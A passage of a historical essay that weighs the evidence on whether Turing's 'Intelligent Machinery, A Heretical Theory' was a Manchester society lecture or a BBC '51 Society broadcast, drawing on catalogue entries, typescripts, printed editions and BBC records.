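# When and Where Turing Gave "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory"

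## What Turing said, and the rival accounts of when and where

"Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" is a short talk by Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician whose work in the 1930s laid the theoretical basis of the modern computer. Turing argues that people could build a machine that learns from experience and thinks, and at the end he imagines such machines overtaking their makers. In the last sentence he says that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control" and refers the audience to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

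Sources differ on where and when Turing spoke those words. Some describe a lecture to a society in Manchester, while others describe a BBC radio broadcast. Most date the talk to 1951, often with a "circa", and some to 1952.

The lecture account comes from the Turing Archive at King's College, Cambridge, which holds the typescripts. Its catalogue entry for *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* describes a lecture "given to '51 Society' at Manchester" and dates it "c. 1951". Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, also calls it a lecture. On *The Turing Test, 1950*, a page of his website The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, he discusses Turing's BBC broadcasts of 1951 and 1952 and then other texts, including this one, which he calls "another 1951 lecture".

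The radio account comes from the philosopher Jack Copeland. In *The Essential Turing*, a collection of Turing's writings, Copeland (2004) describes The '51 Society as a discussion programme that the Home Service, the BBC's general network, produced at its Manchester studio. Each week a guest gave a presentation and a panel then discussed it. The regulars included Max Newman, Manchester's professor of mathematics, the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and Peter Hilton, a younger mathematician in Newman's department. The only source Copeland cites for this, in a footnote, is an interview with Hilton in June 2001. Hilton was in a good position to know about the programme, but he was speaking half a century later. The footnote is attached to the description of the programme, so it is unclear whether Hilton remembered Turing's own appearance on it.

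The two accounts agree on the name and the city but differ on whether the talk was broadcast. Neither narrows the date much. If the programme was named after the year it first aired, as Copeland reports, and then ran for several years, a talk on it could not have been given before 1951 but could easily have been given later.

### Turing in 1951

Turing turned thirty-nine in June 1951. He had worked on German naval codes at Bletchley Park during the war, then designed a computer, the ACE, for the National Physical Laboratory in London. According to the University of Manchester, he joined its mathematics department in September 1948 as a Reader, a senior rank below professor, with the nominal title of deputy director of the computing laboratory. The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in March 1951.

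By then he had also published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950. That paper proposed what people now call the Turing test: a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" covers much of the same ground but spends far more time on how one might educate a thinking machine.

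### The argument of the talk

Turing starts with the slogan "You cannot make a machine to think for you" and says he will question it. He grants that ordinary machinery supports it, since most commercial machines do one specific job, quickly and reliably, over and over again.

Turing says that a mathematical logician cannot argue in this way, because logicians know of theoretically possible machines that do something very close to thinking. Such a machine could check a formal proof in the system of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It could even report whether a given formula of that system was provable or disprovable. If the formula was neither, the machine would run for ever without an answer. He does not think this is so different from what mathematicians had done with Fermat's last theorem,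 which they had by then worked on for hundreds of years.

Turing himself raises a harder objection. By Gödel's theorem, or some similar argument, any machine will fail to give an answer in some cases where a mathematician could. He replies that such a machine's answers can be trusted unless it breaks down, whereas mathematicians sometimes make mistakes. He thinks mathematicians could not sometimes find an entirely new method without also making these mistakes. The machines he has in mind would likewise make mistakes at times and say something new and interesting at others.

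This claim means that Turing expects a greater frequency of true statements from the machine, though he concedes that he cannot make this exact. It would not be enough to promise that the machine will state every truth sooner or later, because a machine that produced all possible statements would do that too. That machine's verdicts would be worthless, since it would produce falsehoods about as often as truths.

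Turing says that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any fixed range of tests, but would give itself away by repeating the same kind of mistake, unable to correct itself or be corrected by anyone else. The machine must therefore learn, and one could start with a comparatively simple machine and let suitable experience make it more elaborate. Copeland suggests that learning is also Turing's real answer to Gödel. Each correction in effect changes the machine into a different one, so a limit on any particular machine need not be a limit on a machine that keeps learning.

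A teacher who knew the machine's wiring could cheat, however, by choosing lessons that simply built a planned structure into it, which Turing thinks almost as bad as hiding a man inside. He therefore separates the jobs of teacher and mechanic. A highly competent schoolmaster teaches the machine but is not allowed detailed knowledge of its inner workings. The mechanic who built it keeps it running but may not teach. If he suspects a fault, he may return the machine to an earlier state and ask for the lessons again from that point. The machine communicates by typewriter. Because it has no hands or feet, no need to eat and no desire to smoke, Turing expects it to spend most of its time on chess, Go and possibly bridge. He adds that the separation serves only to test the mechanic's good faith, and that nobody would bother with it at the experimental stage.

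Turing then describes how the machine would store and use its experience. Its basic memory is a chronological list of every statement made to it or by it, every move it has made and every card it has played. It also keeps what Turing calls "indexes of experiences". One might be an alphabetical index of words with the times they occurred, and another a collection of patterns that had appeared on parts of a Go board. Comparatively late in its education, the machine might also store important parts of its own configuration at each moment, and so begin to remember what its thoughts had been. To make a choice, it looks up the features of its present situation in the indexes, finds what it did in similar situations and how that turned out, and acts accordingly. If the precedents conflict, a crude rule will do at first, such as taking the option with the most votes in its favour. Very late in its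 education, the machine will probably have investigated the matter itself and may have found a better rule. According to Copeland, the indexes appear nowhere else in Turing's writings.

All this requires some idea of a good or bad outcome. Turing's machine would therefore have two keys, one representing pleasure and the other pain, which the schoolmaster would operate. The machine would come to treat other things as desirable or undesirable because they had regularly accompanied one of the keys. It might find certain expressions of anger so ominous that the schoolmaster no longer needed to "apply the cane". Turing had already described a pleasure–pain machine in a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory.

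The last component is a random element. Each machine gets a tape with a random series of 0s and 1s in equal quantities and uses it to make choices, so its development does not depend on experience alone. An experimenter could also fake the tape to force particular choices at, say, ten places. If each choice is between two options, a machine with a random tape has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1024, chance of making the same ten choices. Turing therefore says that about one machine in 1024 "or more" would develop as far as the faked one, presumably because others might do so through different choices. He warns against taking the figure too exactly, since "degree of development" is subjective and the faked machine might also have been lucky in its other choices.

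Turing then turns to the consequences, assuming "for the sake of argument" that such machines are possible. He expects great opposition on religious grounds, unless toleration has advanced a good deal since Galileo, and from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thinks the intellectuals would probably be wrong to worry, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep their intelligence up to the machines' standard. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Turing therefore concludes that they would at some stage take control.

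*Erewhon*, which Turing cites for the point, is Butler's satirical 1872 novel about an imaginary country whose people destroyed most of their machines for fear that machines would evolve and supplant them. Turing had been thinking about the book for at least a year or so. The bibliography of his 1950 paper lists chapters 23 to 25, "The Book of the Machines", though it misdates the novel to 1865. In 2004, Copeland called the talk's closing vision "comic-strip stuff", but he also took it as evidence of how well Turing grasped the potential of computers when the only ones that existed were tiny.

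The text gives almost no evidence of when or where Turing delivered it. He mentions no date, society, listeners or other speaker. He calls the piece "this paper", whereas in his BBC talk of May 1951 he says "this talk" and names an earlier speaker in the series. He also mentions *Principia Mathematica* and Gödel without explaining either, which a Home Service audience would probably have found hard to follow. Both points slightly favour a lecture, but a guest on a discussion programme might well read out a paper, and Turing did not always make his broadcasts easy to follow.

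### Two broadcasts with firm dates

Turing did speak on the radio about thinking machines on at least two other occasions, and the heretical talk is easily confused with them. Both were broadcast on the Third Programme, which the BBC had opened in 1946 for serious talks, music and drama.

The earlier of the two is "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated on 3 July. It was part of a series of five talks by British computer pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, reconstructs the series from transcripts that BBC staff made from the recordings, which have not survived. Douglas Hartree spoke on 5 May, Newman on 8 May, Turing on 15 May, Freddie Williams on 2 June and Maurice Wilkes on 5 June.

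Other records agree with these dates. The BBC's listing for the repeat, *Automatic Calculating Machines*, includes the note "The recorded broadcast of May 15" and lists the next talk as "tomorrow". That fits 3 July, because Jones dates the repeat of Williams's talk to 4 July. The entry for *Can digital computers think?* in the Turing Archive at King's College also dates Turing's annotated script to 15 May.

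The other broadcast is a discussion, "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?", between Turing, Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Copeland's introduction to *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952) states that the BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952 and broadcast it on 14 and 23 January. The BBC listing for 14 January names the same four speakers, and the listing for 23 January describes the programme as the recorded broadcast of the 14th. The catalogue entry for the script at King's, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, also gives both transmission dates.

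The BBC takes these listings from its magazine *Radio Times* and warns that they show what it had scheduled, which could change, so they don't prove that a programme was broadcast. The evidence for the May talk is stronger, because Jones found a review by Martin Armstrong, who heard it, in *The Listener*, another BBC magazine. Armstrong describes wanting to put up his hand every few minutes and ask Turing what he meant.

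| Title | Form | Network | Date | Strength of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can Digital Computers Think?" | Scripted talk | Third Programme | 15 May 1951, repeated 3 July 1951 | Strong: listing, BBC transcript, annotated script, review |
| "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?" | Discussion among four speakers | Third Programme | Recorded 10 January 1952, broadcast 14 and 23 January 1952 | Strong: listings for both dates, script with matching catalogue dates |
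| "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" | Lecture to the '51 Society, or talk on a radio programme of that name | None, or the Home Service | About 1951 | Weak: approximate catalogue date, interview fifty years later |

The confusion is understandable because the two talks overlap in subject. In the May broadcast, too, Turing considers machines that think better than people do, and puts the danger "within the next millennium" if it comes at all. Diane Proudfoot's *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes that remark and then, after the words "And then, he said", quotes the line about machines taking control, as though Turing had said both on one occasion. But the main arguments are quite different. In the broadcast Turing reasons that a digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine, so if the brain is a machine of a suitable kind, a computer with enough storage and speed could imitate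 it. He says little about how to write the program except that the process should resemble teaching, whereas the schoolmaster and the indexes come from the heretical talk.

Even accounts of the well-documented broadcast contain an error. Turing's May talk was the third in the series, but his mother, Sara Turing, calls it the second in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*, a chapter of her 1959 biography of him, and Copeland does the same. Her list of the other speakers leaves out Hartree, which probably explains the mistake.

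Turing's mother also calls the May talk his "first broadcast". If she was right, and if the heretical talk was broadcast at all, it was broadcast after 15 May 1951. But she lost track of Hartree, so she could also have missed a programme made in Manchester.

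## The typescripts and the printed editions

King's College, Cambridge, holds three typed copies of the talk in two files. The Turing Archive lists two copies under AMT/B/4 and the third under AMT/B/20.

| Copy | File | Page numbers | Sheets | How it reached King's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typescript | AMT/B/4 | 1–10 | 10 | Through the A. M. Turing Trust, by 1977 |
| Carbon typescript | AMT/B/4 | 96–101 | 6 | Through the A. M. Turing Trust, by 1977 |
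| Typescript | AMT/B/20 | Not in the catalogue | 6 | Between 1984 and 1996, among papers from various sources |

The two copies in AMT/B/4 must come from separate typings, since one is ten pages long and the other six. The copy in AMT/B/20 is also six pages long, so it may be the top copy that goes with the six-page carbon in AMT/B/4. Anyone could check this by comparing the line breaks in the two.

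At least one of the three is not Turing's own typing. For *The Essential Turing*, Copeland used a typescript from AMT/B/4 marked "Typist's Typescript", but he does not say which of the two versions it was. Near the end, a handwritten phrase has the marginal note "Inserted from Turing's Typescript". So Turing had his own typescript, a typist copied it, and somebody later used it to restore words missing from the copy. Turing's typescript may be one of the other two copies at King's, or it may be lost.

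A friend or colleague who handled the papers after Turing's death seems more likely to have made the comparison than Turing or his mother. Turing would hardly have called himself "Turing", and his mother called him "Alan" when she labelled one of her keepsakes "Alan at Barton House", according to *Supplementary catalogue of papers and correspondence of Alan Mathison Turing FRS* (Alton and Harper, 1985).

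The high page numbers on the carbon suggest that it was once part of a longer bundle. Alton and Harper describe a similar typed copy of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", kept in Sara Turing's ring binder, with pages numbered both 2 to 40 and 146 to 184. Both runs contain 39 numbers, so the second presumably gives the same sheets a place in a larger collection. The carbon of the heretical talk would fit earlier in such a collection, though the catalogues do not connect the two. If someone typed the carbon for a collection of Turing's writings, it may have nothing to do with the occasion on which he spoke. Sara Turing corresponded about a possible "Collected Works" in 1971–72, but the binder also contains a note in Alan Turing's handwriting, so at least some of that material dates from his lifetime.

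### Where the catalogue's description came from

The catalogue's phrase "a lecture given to '51 Society' at Manchester" probably goes back to 1977, when the Contemporary Scientific Archives Centre produced the first full catalogue of Turing's papers. According to the introduction to the present catalogue, which is also available as The National Archives' *The Papers of Alan Mathison Turing*, King's had permission to reproduce the text of the 1977 catalogue and its 1985 supplement. The phrase cannot have originated in the supplement, because Alton and Harper added only two items to the section on publications and lectures, and this talk was not one of them.

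However, King's must have edited the older entry for AMT/B/4 after 1977, because it refers readers to AMT/B/20, which was not in the collection then. The 1977 catalogue would show whether the entry already gave the society and the date. The description of AMT/B/20 adds no independent support, since King's catalogued that file later and used almost the same words. The National Archives' record of the file repeats them.

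It is harder to find out who told the cataloguers about the '51 Society. King's thanks Donald Michie, Jean Michie and Robin Gandy for help identifying and describing "several items", without saying which. Donald Michie had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park and later became a leading researcher in artificial intelligence. Gandy, a logician, was Turing's friend and one of his executors. Either man could have known about the talk at first hand. The best place to look is probably the file catalogued as "*Turing Trust* location lists" in Michie's papers at the British Library. It contains lists of the Trust's holdings and a report by the Archives Centre on the collection at King's.

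King's puts a title or description in inverted commas when the words appear on the document itself, so the punctuation of its entry for AMT/B/4 may show where the society's name came from. The entry prints the name as '51 Society', and the first mark could be either an opening inverted comma or the apostrophe that shortens 1951. If it is an inverted comma, someone had written "51 Society" on a typescript and the archivists copied it. If it is an apostrophe, the closing mark is a mistake and the archivists may have taken the name from any source. The entry for AMT/B/20 has no closing mark, which slightly favours the apostrophe. On either reading, the words "a lecture given to" and the date "c. 1951" are the archivists' own.

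The archivists could have inferred both the lecture and the date from the name "'51 Society". Someone who didn't know that this was a radio programme would naturally assume that a society had invited Turing to speak, and guess that he did so in about 1951. If they did infer it this way, the catalogue is evidence for little beyond the name. If Michie or Gandy remembered the occasion, the description deserves much more weight, although the "circa" suggests that neither could supply a date.

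Copeland reports the title of the typescript he used and the handwritten marks on it, but no date or venue, and he too dates the talk "c.1951". A date on the sheets would have made the "circa" unnecessary, so this is fairly good evidence that his copy is undated, and weaker evidence that the other two are.

The neighbouring files show how the cataloguers described a typescript when they knew more about it. AMT/B/5 and AMT/B/6, which also came through the Turing Trust, hold the scripts of the May 1951 talk and the January 1952 discussion, and the Turing Archive labels both as broadcasts. The typescript in AMT/B/6 is undated, but its catalogue entry gives both dates on which the discussion was broadcast, so the cataloguers must have found them elsewhere. They could have taken the first, 14 January 1952, from Sara Turing's biography, along with the date of the May talk.

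The same cataloguers were willing to call a script a broadcast, but did not do so here. This favours a lecture only if they could have found out about a broadcast. Anyone with the biography could look up the two Third Programme broadcasts, but a regional discussion programme would have been much easier to miss.

The archivists also put the talk in Section B, which contains published papers and lectures or talks "known to have been delivered", and kept unpublished work in Section C. This placement might mean they had good evidence that Turing gave the talk. But Sara Turing had already printed it by then, so it may have qualified as a published text.

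### The printings of 1959, 1996, 1999 and 2004

Sara Turing was the first to publish the talk. According to Copeland, she included it, with some errors, on pages 128 to 134 of her 1959 biography, *Alan M. Turing*. The contents list of the 2012 reissue shows a mainly biographical part and a second part on Alan Turing's scientific work. The talk is almost certainly in the second part, in the chapter *Computing Machinery*, which opens with John von Neumann's summary of Turing's theory of automata. Sara Turing's account of the broadcasts is four chapters earlier, in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*.

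She may have put the talk where there was room, since that earlier chapter takes up only two pages in the reissue and the talk would have added about seven. Its placement does not necessarily mean that she didn't think of it as a broadcast.

Her dealings with the BBC could be more informative. On one copy of the January 1952 discussion script, she wrote that she was sending it "with the consent of the BBC", so she knew that the BBC might have a say in what happened to Turing's scripts. If the first edition includes thanks to the BBC for the heretical talk, that would be evidence of a broadcast, recorded only five years after Turing's death. The letters she received in 1957 and 1958 while preparing the book, also at King's, might show who gave her the text and what they told her about it.

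The next printing appeared in 1996 in *Philosophia Mathematica*, volume 4, pages 256 to 260. Its pages name Turing as author and P. N. Furbank, Turing's friend and executor, as copyright holder. They name no editor, although writers often call this Copeland's edition, and they give no date or venue for the talk.

Copeland does not claim the 1996 journal printing. In *The Essential Turing* he writes that "the present edition" first appeared in 1999, and his note on the text mentions Sara Turing's printing but not the journal's. The journal's wording also differs from his. He could have suggested the talk to the journal, but there is no sign that he did. A citation of the 1996 printing should therefore name only Turing.

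Copeland's own edition appeared in *A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts on Machine Intelligence by Alan Turing*, on pages 445 to 476 of *Machine Intelligence 15*. The database dblp lists it under 1995, probably the year of the meeting that led to the volume, but Copeland gives the publication date as 1999. The later date fits a file at King's, *Alan Turing*, which contains Copeland's typescript of the piece and is dated 1997–1998. Some citations make this printing look older than the one in *Philosophia Mathematica*, but it came out three years later.

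The title shows how Copeland classified the three texts at the time. His notes in *The Essential Turing* trace both the heretical talk and "Can Digital Computers Think?" to this publication, and the third text is presumably the January 1952 discussion. "Can Digital Computers Think?" and the discussion were certainly broadcasts, so the "lecture" must be the heretical talk. Copeland sometimes calls a radio talk a "lecture", including the one of May 1951, so the word alone would prove little. But if he had thought that all three texts came from the radio, he would have counted three broadcasts in his title.

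Copeland first called the talk a lecture, perhaps because of the catalogue's wording, but by 2004 he had changed his mind. *The Essential Turing* reprints his edition but introduces the talk as a presentation on a radio programme. His interview with Peter Hilton took place between the two publications, so it probably explains the change. Michie advised on the catalogue and co-edited *Machine Intelligence 15*, but there is no evidence that he influenced the title.

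The 2004 printing also has the line "Printed with the permission of the BBC and the Estate of Alan Turing" at the foot of the talk's first page. Copeland prints the same line under the talk of May 1951. The line may not be confirmation from the BBC that it broadcast the talk. Once Copeland believed that Turing had given the talk on the radio, he or his publisher would have asked the BBC for permission, and the BBC could have agreed without looking for a record of the programme. If someone did look, the correspondence about permission might contain a date. It would also help to know whether the 1999 printing has the line, because that would mean that Copeland had connected the talk with the BBC before he interviewed Hilton.

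### A missing phrase

The printed editions differ in a sentence near the end, where Turing reassures intellectuals who fear for their jobs. In the 1996 text, he says they would have plenty to do "in trying, say, to keep one's intelligence up" to the machines' standard. Copeland's text instead has "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", followed by "i.e. in trying to keep one's intelligence up".

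The difference affects the meaning. In the shorter version, keeping up with the machines is just one example of what people might do, while in the longer one Turing explains that keeping up would mean working hard to understand the machines' statements.

Someone restored the longer phrase by hand in the typist's copy, and the marginal note is good evidence that the phrase is Turing's. The typist probably left it out by accident, since "trying" occurs three times within a couple of lines, making it easy to lose one's place. In the typed sentence, there would be plenty to do, "i.e. in trying to keep one's intelligence up", which is awkward because "i.e." has nothing to explain without the missing phrase. Someone who had only the faulty version might well have changed it to "in trying, say, to keep".

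If so, the 1996 text descends from a copy without the restored phrase. Sara Turing, a later typist or someone at the journal could have tidied the sentence. Her 1959 pages and the typescript in AMT/B/20 are the obvious places to look for the word "say". Alternatively, Turing may have revised the sentence himself, and a copy with the shorter wording in his handwriting would be strong evidence of that.

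Copeland marks the phrase in a slightly confusing way. He puts it in square brackets and explains in a note that it is handwritten. But in an earlier note, on a missing "of" that he supplied himself, he says that words in square brackets do not appear in the typescript. A reader who saw only that note could take the phrase for an editor's guess. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the longer version from *The Essential Turing* without the brackets, so the phrase looks like part of the typed text.

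None of this helps to date the talk. Neither version refers to a datable event, and the annotator could have made the marginal insertion the same week the typist finished or twenty years later. The variant also doesn't show what Turing said aloud. The handwritten addition came from an existing typescript, so it shouldn't be treated as a speaker's last-minute change. Turing could have spoken the longer sentence even though this copy originally lacked part of it.

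### "This paper"

Turing's wording gives a little more evidence about the kind of text he was writing. He calls the piece "this paper" in its third sentence, whereas the broadcast of May 1951 has "this talk". In the next paragraph he mentions "the slogan quoted above", which makes sense to a reader but is odd for a listener.

These expressions suggest that Turing wrote the piece for readers, or in the style of a formal paper for a learned audience. Academics often read papers aloud, and Alton and Harper describe "Checking a large routine" as "a paper given by Turing" at a Cambridge conference in June 1949. So "paper" fits a lecture to a society well, and it also fits a text that Turing wrote for another purpose and later took to a radio studio.

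The word "paper" fits a script written specially for radio less well than it fits a society lecture. Turing knew how to write a radio script by the middle of May 1951, so the wording is a little easier to explain if the heretical talk came first. But he would have had no reason to write a society lecture in a broadcaster's style at any date, and he may not have bothered to revise an old text for a discussion programme. A copy with his corrections for reading aloud would be better evidence. The script of the May broadcast in AMT/B/5 has handwritten annotations, but the catalogue mentions none on any copy of the heretical talk.

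## Was the '51 Society talk a radio broadcast?

The '51 Society was certainly a radio programme, and there is evidence for this independent of Copeland. Robert Stead, the BBC's head of programmes for the North Region when it began, describes its origin in an oral history interview, transcribed in Connected Histories of the BBC's *Robert Stead (interview 5)* (2018). He had taken his talks staff to a pub at Grassington in Yorkshire, and he singled out The '51 Society among the programme ideas that came out of the trip. Graham Miller handled it for most of the time Stead could remember. Stead thought it "an enormous success" and was sad that it never moved to television.

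Stead was speaking decades later, and the launch year of 1951 comes from his interviewer, a former colleague. The interviewer quotes old issues of *Radio Times* elsewhere in the conversation, so he may have looked the year up, but he could also have taken it from the programme's name. Neither man mentions Turing.

The BBC recorded a later discussion for the series "The Fifty-One Society" on 18 March 1958, according to *National Superiority and Inferiority*, an entry in Wolfson College's online archive on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. The Home Service broadcast the 45-minute programme in the North Region at 9.15 p.m. on 26 March. The series was therefore still running about seven years after its launch, which fits Copeland's statement that it ran for several years.

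The programme may not have been broadcast nationally. Copeland writes only that the Home Service produced it, and the BBC's regions made many programmes for their own listeners. Stead's region stretched from Berwick down to Lincolnshire and shared one of its transmitters with Northern Ireland. Regional producers competed for places on the national network, and even *Gardeners' Question Time*, which Stead created in 1947, did not get one until 1957. Unless the BBC also chose Turing's edition for national broadcast, few people in London or Cambridge could have heard it.

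### What Hilton could have told Copeland

Stead and Wolfson College confirm that the programme existed, but only Copeland says Turing appeared on it. He cites his interview with Hilton but no BBC document. Hilton had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park and in Manchester, and would probably have remembered discussing a talk on the radio with him.

However, the footnote in which Copeland cites the interview supports his description of the programme, not his statement that Turing spoke on it.

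Hilton may have told Copeland that he remembered Turing giving the talk. That would be valuable testimony, but Hilton had often heard Turing discuss thinking machines, and after fifty years he might have confused this talk with another occasion.

Alternatively, Hilton may only have explained what The '51 Society was. Copeland worked from a typescript in AMT/B/4, and the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/4* entry already connected the talk with a '51 Society in Manchester. Once Hilton had told him that this was a radio programme, Copeland could have inferred that Turing had spoken on the radio. The inference would be reasonable, but Hilton would not be a witness to the broadcast. The radio account would also depend on the same catalogue entry as the lecture account, so the two would not be independent evidence that Turing spoke to the '51 Society. Copeland's notes from the interview might show what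 Hilton said.

### One event with two descriptions

The lecture and the broadcast may well be the same event. The programme worked much like a meeting of a learned society, where a guest gives a paper and the members discuss it, so anyone who took part could naturally have said that Turing gave a lecture to the '51 Society.

The alternative is that Manchester had two '51 Societies, one of them on the radio, and that Turing spoke to the other. This is unlikely because the name is unusual, and neither King's nor Hodges describes a separate club. Turing could also easily have become a guest on the programme through Newman, who was a regular on the panel and the professor of mathematics in Turing's department.

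But even if Turing did give the talk to the programme's panel, the BBC may not have broadcast it. In 1958 eight days passed between recording and transmission, and a producer could have dropped a recording they disliked. The North Region also made at least one trial recording. In the Connected Histories of the BBC interview, Stead's interviewer reads from a 1946 *Radio Times* article about "Public Inquiry", a series of public debates that Stead was about to produce. The article describes a session recorded two weeks earlier as a guide for the producer. If Miller and his colleagues tried out The '51 Society in the same way, Turing could have spoken at a trial session. There is no sign that he did, but it would explain why people remembered a talk to the '51 Society and nobody listed a broadcast.

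### The search for a BBC record

The best evidence against a broadcast comes from Allan Jones, who worked from BBC transcripts. In his 2004 article, Jones counts 24 BBC broadcasts about computers between 1946 and the end of 1956, excluding repeats. He states that, apart from the January 1952 discussion, none of the speakers in the May and June 1951 series took part in another BBC broadcast about computers. If he is right, the BBC did not broadcast the heretical talk after that series, though his statement does not cover the months before it.

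Jones, though, probably had not considered that this talk might have been a broadcast. He cites Copeland's 1999 edition, which has "A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts" in its title, and in a note he refers to "neither of Turing's radio broadcasts", so he evidently believed there were two. *The Essential Turing*, in which Copeland reclassified the talk as a radio broadcast, came out in the same year as Jones's article, probably too late for him to use.

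This excuse does not apply to Jones's later survey, *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (2016), which lists broadcasts on computers and the brain from 1946 to 1956 "for which texts survive". The list includes Turing's two Third Programme broadcasts but not the heretical talk. The talk's text survives, so Jones could have included it if he had known of Copeland's account and accepted it. He doesn't mention the account, so he may not have known of it.

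The list is also incomplete. Jones describes it in one place as selective and in another as a list of the broadcasts he is aware of. He writes that Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist who built small robots called tortoises, gave more than 20 BBC broadcasts after his first, but the list includes only six of Walter's. Some of the others were on television or for overseas listeners, and may have been about other subjects. One of the six, "Mind and Machines", went out only on the West of England Home Service in February 1948. So Jones was willing to include regional programmes, but he lists none from the North Region.

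He could easily have missed a programme made in Manchester, even if he had read every file on computing in the BBC's main collection of files on radio talks. Most of the computer talks he found on the Third Programme had the same producer, T. S. Gregory, whose interest in philosophy and theology probably drew him to the subject. The '51 Society had its own producers, and the BBC files regional programmes separately. The BBC Written Archives Centre's *Radio Talks (R51)*, a guide to the main collection, explains that the regions produced their own series and lists "Regional talks" and "Talks scripts" as related collections.

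The BBC's Written Archives Centre might have no script of Turing's talk even if the BBC broadcast it. Wolfson College notes that the Centre has transcripts of several editions of The Fifty-One Society, but that the one from March 1958 was not among them or in the programme file. Henry Hardy transcribed a surviving recording instead. The BBC had broadcast that edition, so a missing transcript would be very weak evidence that it did not broadcast Turing's. A recording of Turing's edition would be a remarkable find, because there is no known recording of Turing's voice, according to Hodges in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*.

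The 1958 discussion also went by three titles, so a search for "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" could fail even if the BBC had a full record of the programme. Searching for the series and for Turing's name would be better.

Copeland cites no published listings, and general web searches have turned up none for the programme's first edition or for one with Turing. Such searches are no substitute for going through the BBC's own database of *Radio Times* listings, though the database may also have gaps. According to The Next Web's *The BBC debuts Genome, a database covering all Radio Times listings* (2014), the BBC still wanted to add regional variations and departures from the schedule when it launched the database. *Radio Times* had printed regional editions since July 1945, so the listing for a programme broadcast only in the north might appear only in the northern edition.

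Turing's absence from the database would therefore mean little. A check of every northern edition from January 1951 to June 1954 would be much more informative if the listings regularly named the guest on The '51 Society but never named Turing. Even then, the BBC could have changed the programme at short notice.

The BBC's own logs, which the BBC Written Archives Centre calls "Programmes-As-Broadcast", would be better evidence than *Radio Times* because they record what the BBC actually transmitted. The BBC's Central Registry kept them with contributors' contracts, and the Centre also has files on individual contributors. Since nobody knows the month, it would probably be quickest to look for a contract with Turing and use its date to find the right log. A contract alone would show only that the BBC had engaged him, since he might have withdrawn or the producer might have dropped the recording.

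### The length and style of the talk

The printed text has about 2,000 words. At 140 words a minute, a fairly ordinary pace for reading aloud, Turing would have needed about 14 minutes.

He may have spoken more slowly than that. His broadcast of May 1951 has roughly 2,400 words, and Jones puts every talk in that series at about 20 minutes, or around 120 words a minute. At that pace, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" would have taken nearly 17 minutes. Either way, a 45-minute programme would have left about half an hour for the panel.

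A length of 14 to 17 minutes fits Copeland's description of the programme well and seems short for a society that had invited a speaker for the evening. But the only edition with a recorded length is from 1958, and early ones may have differed. A club might also have wanted a brief paper with plenty of time for argument, and Turing may not have read the text exactly as written. The length makes a radio discussion a little more likely but does not rule out an ordinary lecture.

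The style is slight evidence against a broadcast. The BBC Written Archives Centre says that talks producers in the early days of radio edited scripts to sound like someone speaking to one person rather than addressing a meeting. A producer who did this would surely have changed "this paper" and "the slogan quoted above" in Turing's text.

By 1951, however, some producers gave their speakers little direction. Maurice Wilkes told Jones that Gregory gave him no briefing for his talk in the May and June series and asked only that he pronounce certain words differently. It is also possible that the surviving typescripts are copies of what Turing wrote before anyone at the BBC saw it.

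### The earliest and latest possible dates

If Turing gave the talk on the programme, he gave it no earlier than the first edition, or a trial session if there was one. Nobody has published the date of the first edition. Copeland and the person who interviewed Stead give only the year, 1951, so on their evidence Turing could have spoken as early as January.

Sara Turing said that the May talk was her son's first broadcast. Her remark helps date the heretical talk only if the BBC broadcast that talk too. She would still be right if Turing had given it before 15 May as an ordinary lecture, or in a session that the BBC never transmitted.

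She did follow his radio work with interest. In *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* she recalls listening to the recording of the May talk at his house. Turing "stoutly refused" to join her, though he found the courage to listen to the repeat in July. She also reports what her friends thought of the discussion in January 1952. Her account moves from the May series to that discussion without mentioning The '51 Society.

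Her silence is some evidence against a broadcast during those eight months. She printed the heretical talk in the same book, so if she knew the BBC had broadcast it, she had good reason to say so. But she may not have known. She could hear the Third Programme talks herself or learn of them from friends, whereas she could easily have missed a programme for the north of England unless Turing told her about it. He may not have told her, given that he would not sit in the same room as his own recording.

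The only firm latest date for the talk is Turing's death, which *The Life and Significance of Alan Turing* (Dickinson, 2015) dates to 7 June 1954. The end of the programme doesn't narrow the range, because the BBC was still making it nearly four years later. Nor does the discussion of January 1952, because Turing could have returned to the subject on another programme afterwards. He could therefore have given a talk on The '51 Society in any year from 1951 to 1954.

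There is still a reasonable case for 1951. The university's new Ferranti computer arrived in Manchester that February. From May to September, as Jones describes, visitors to the Festival of Britain, a national exhibition, could play the simple game Nim against another Ferranti machine. A new discussion programme in Manchester would therefore have had an obvious topic and a well-known local speaker. But the same reasons would have applied in 1952, when the Third Programme still considered thinking machines worth a four-person discussion.

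## How later writers date, place and quote the talk

Later writers often state the talk's year more firmly than the evidence allows. Most of what they say goes back to either the catalogue at King's College or Copeland's *The Essential Turing*, and both give only "c. 1951". Writers who follow the catalogue call the talk a lecture, and those who follow Copeland call it a broadcast.

### Hodges and Proudfoot

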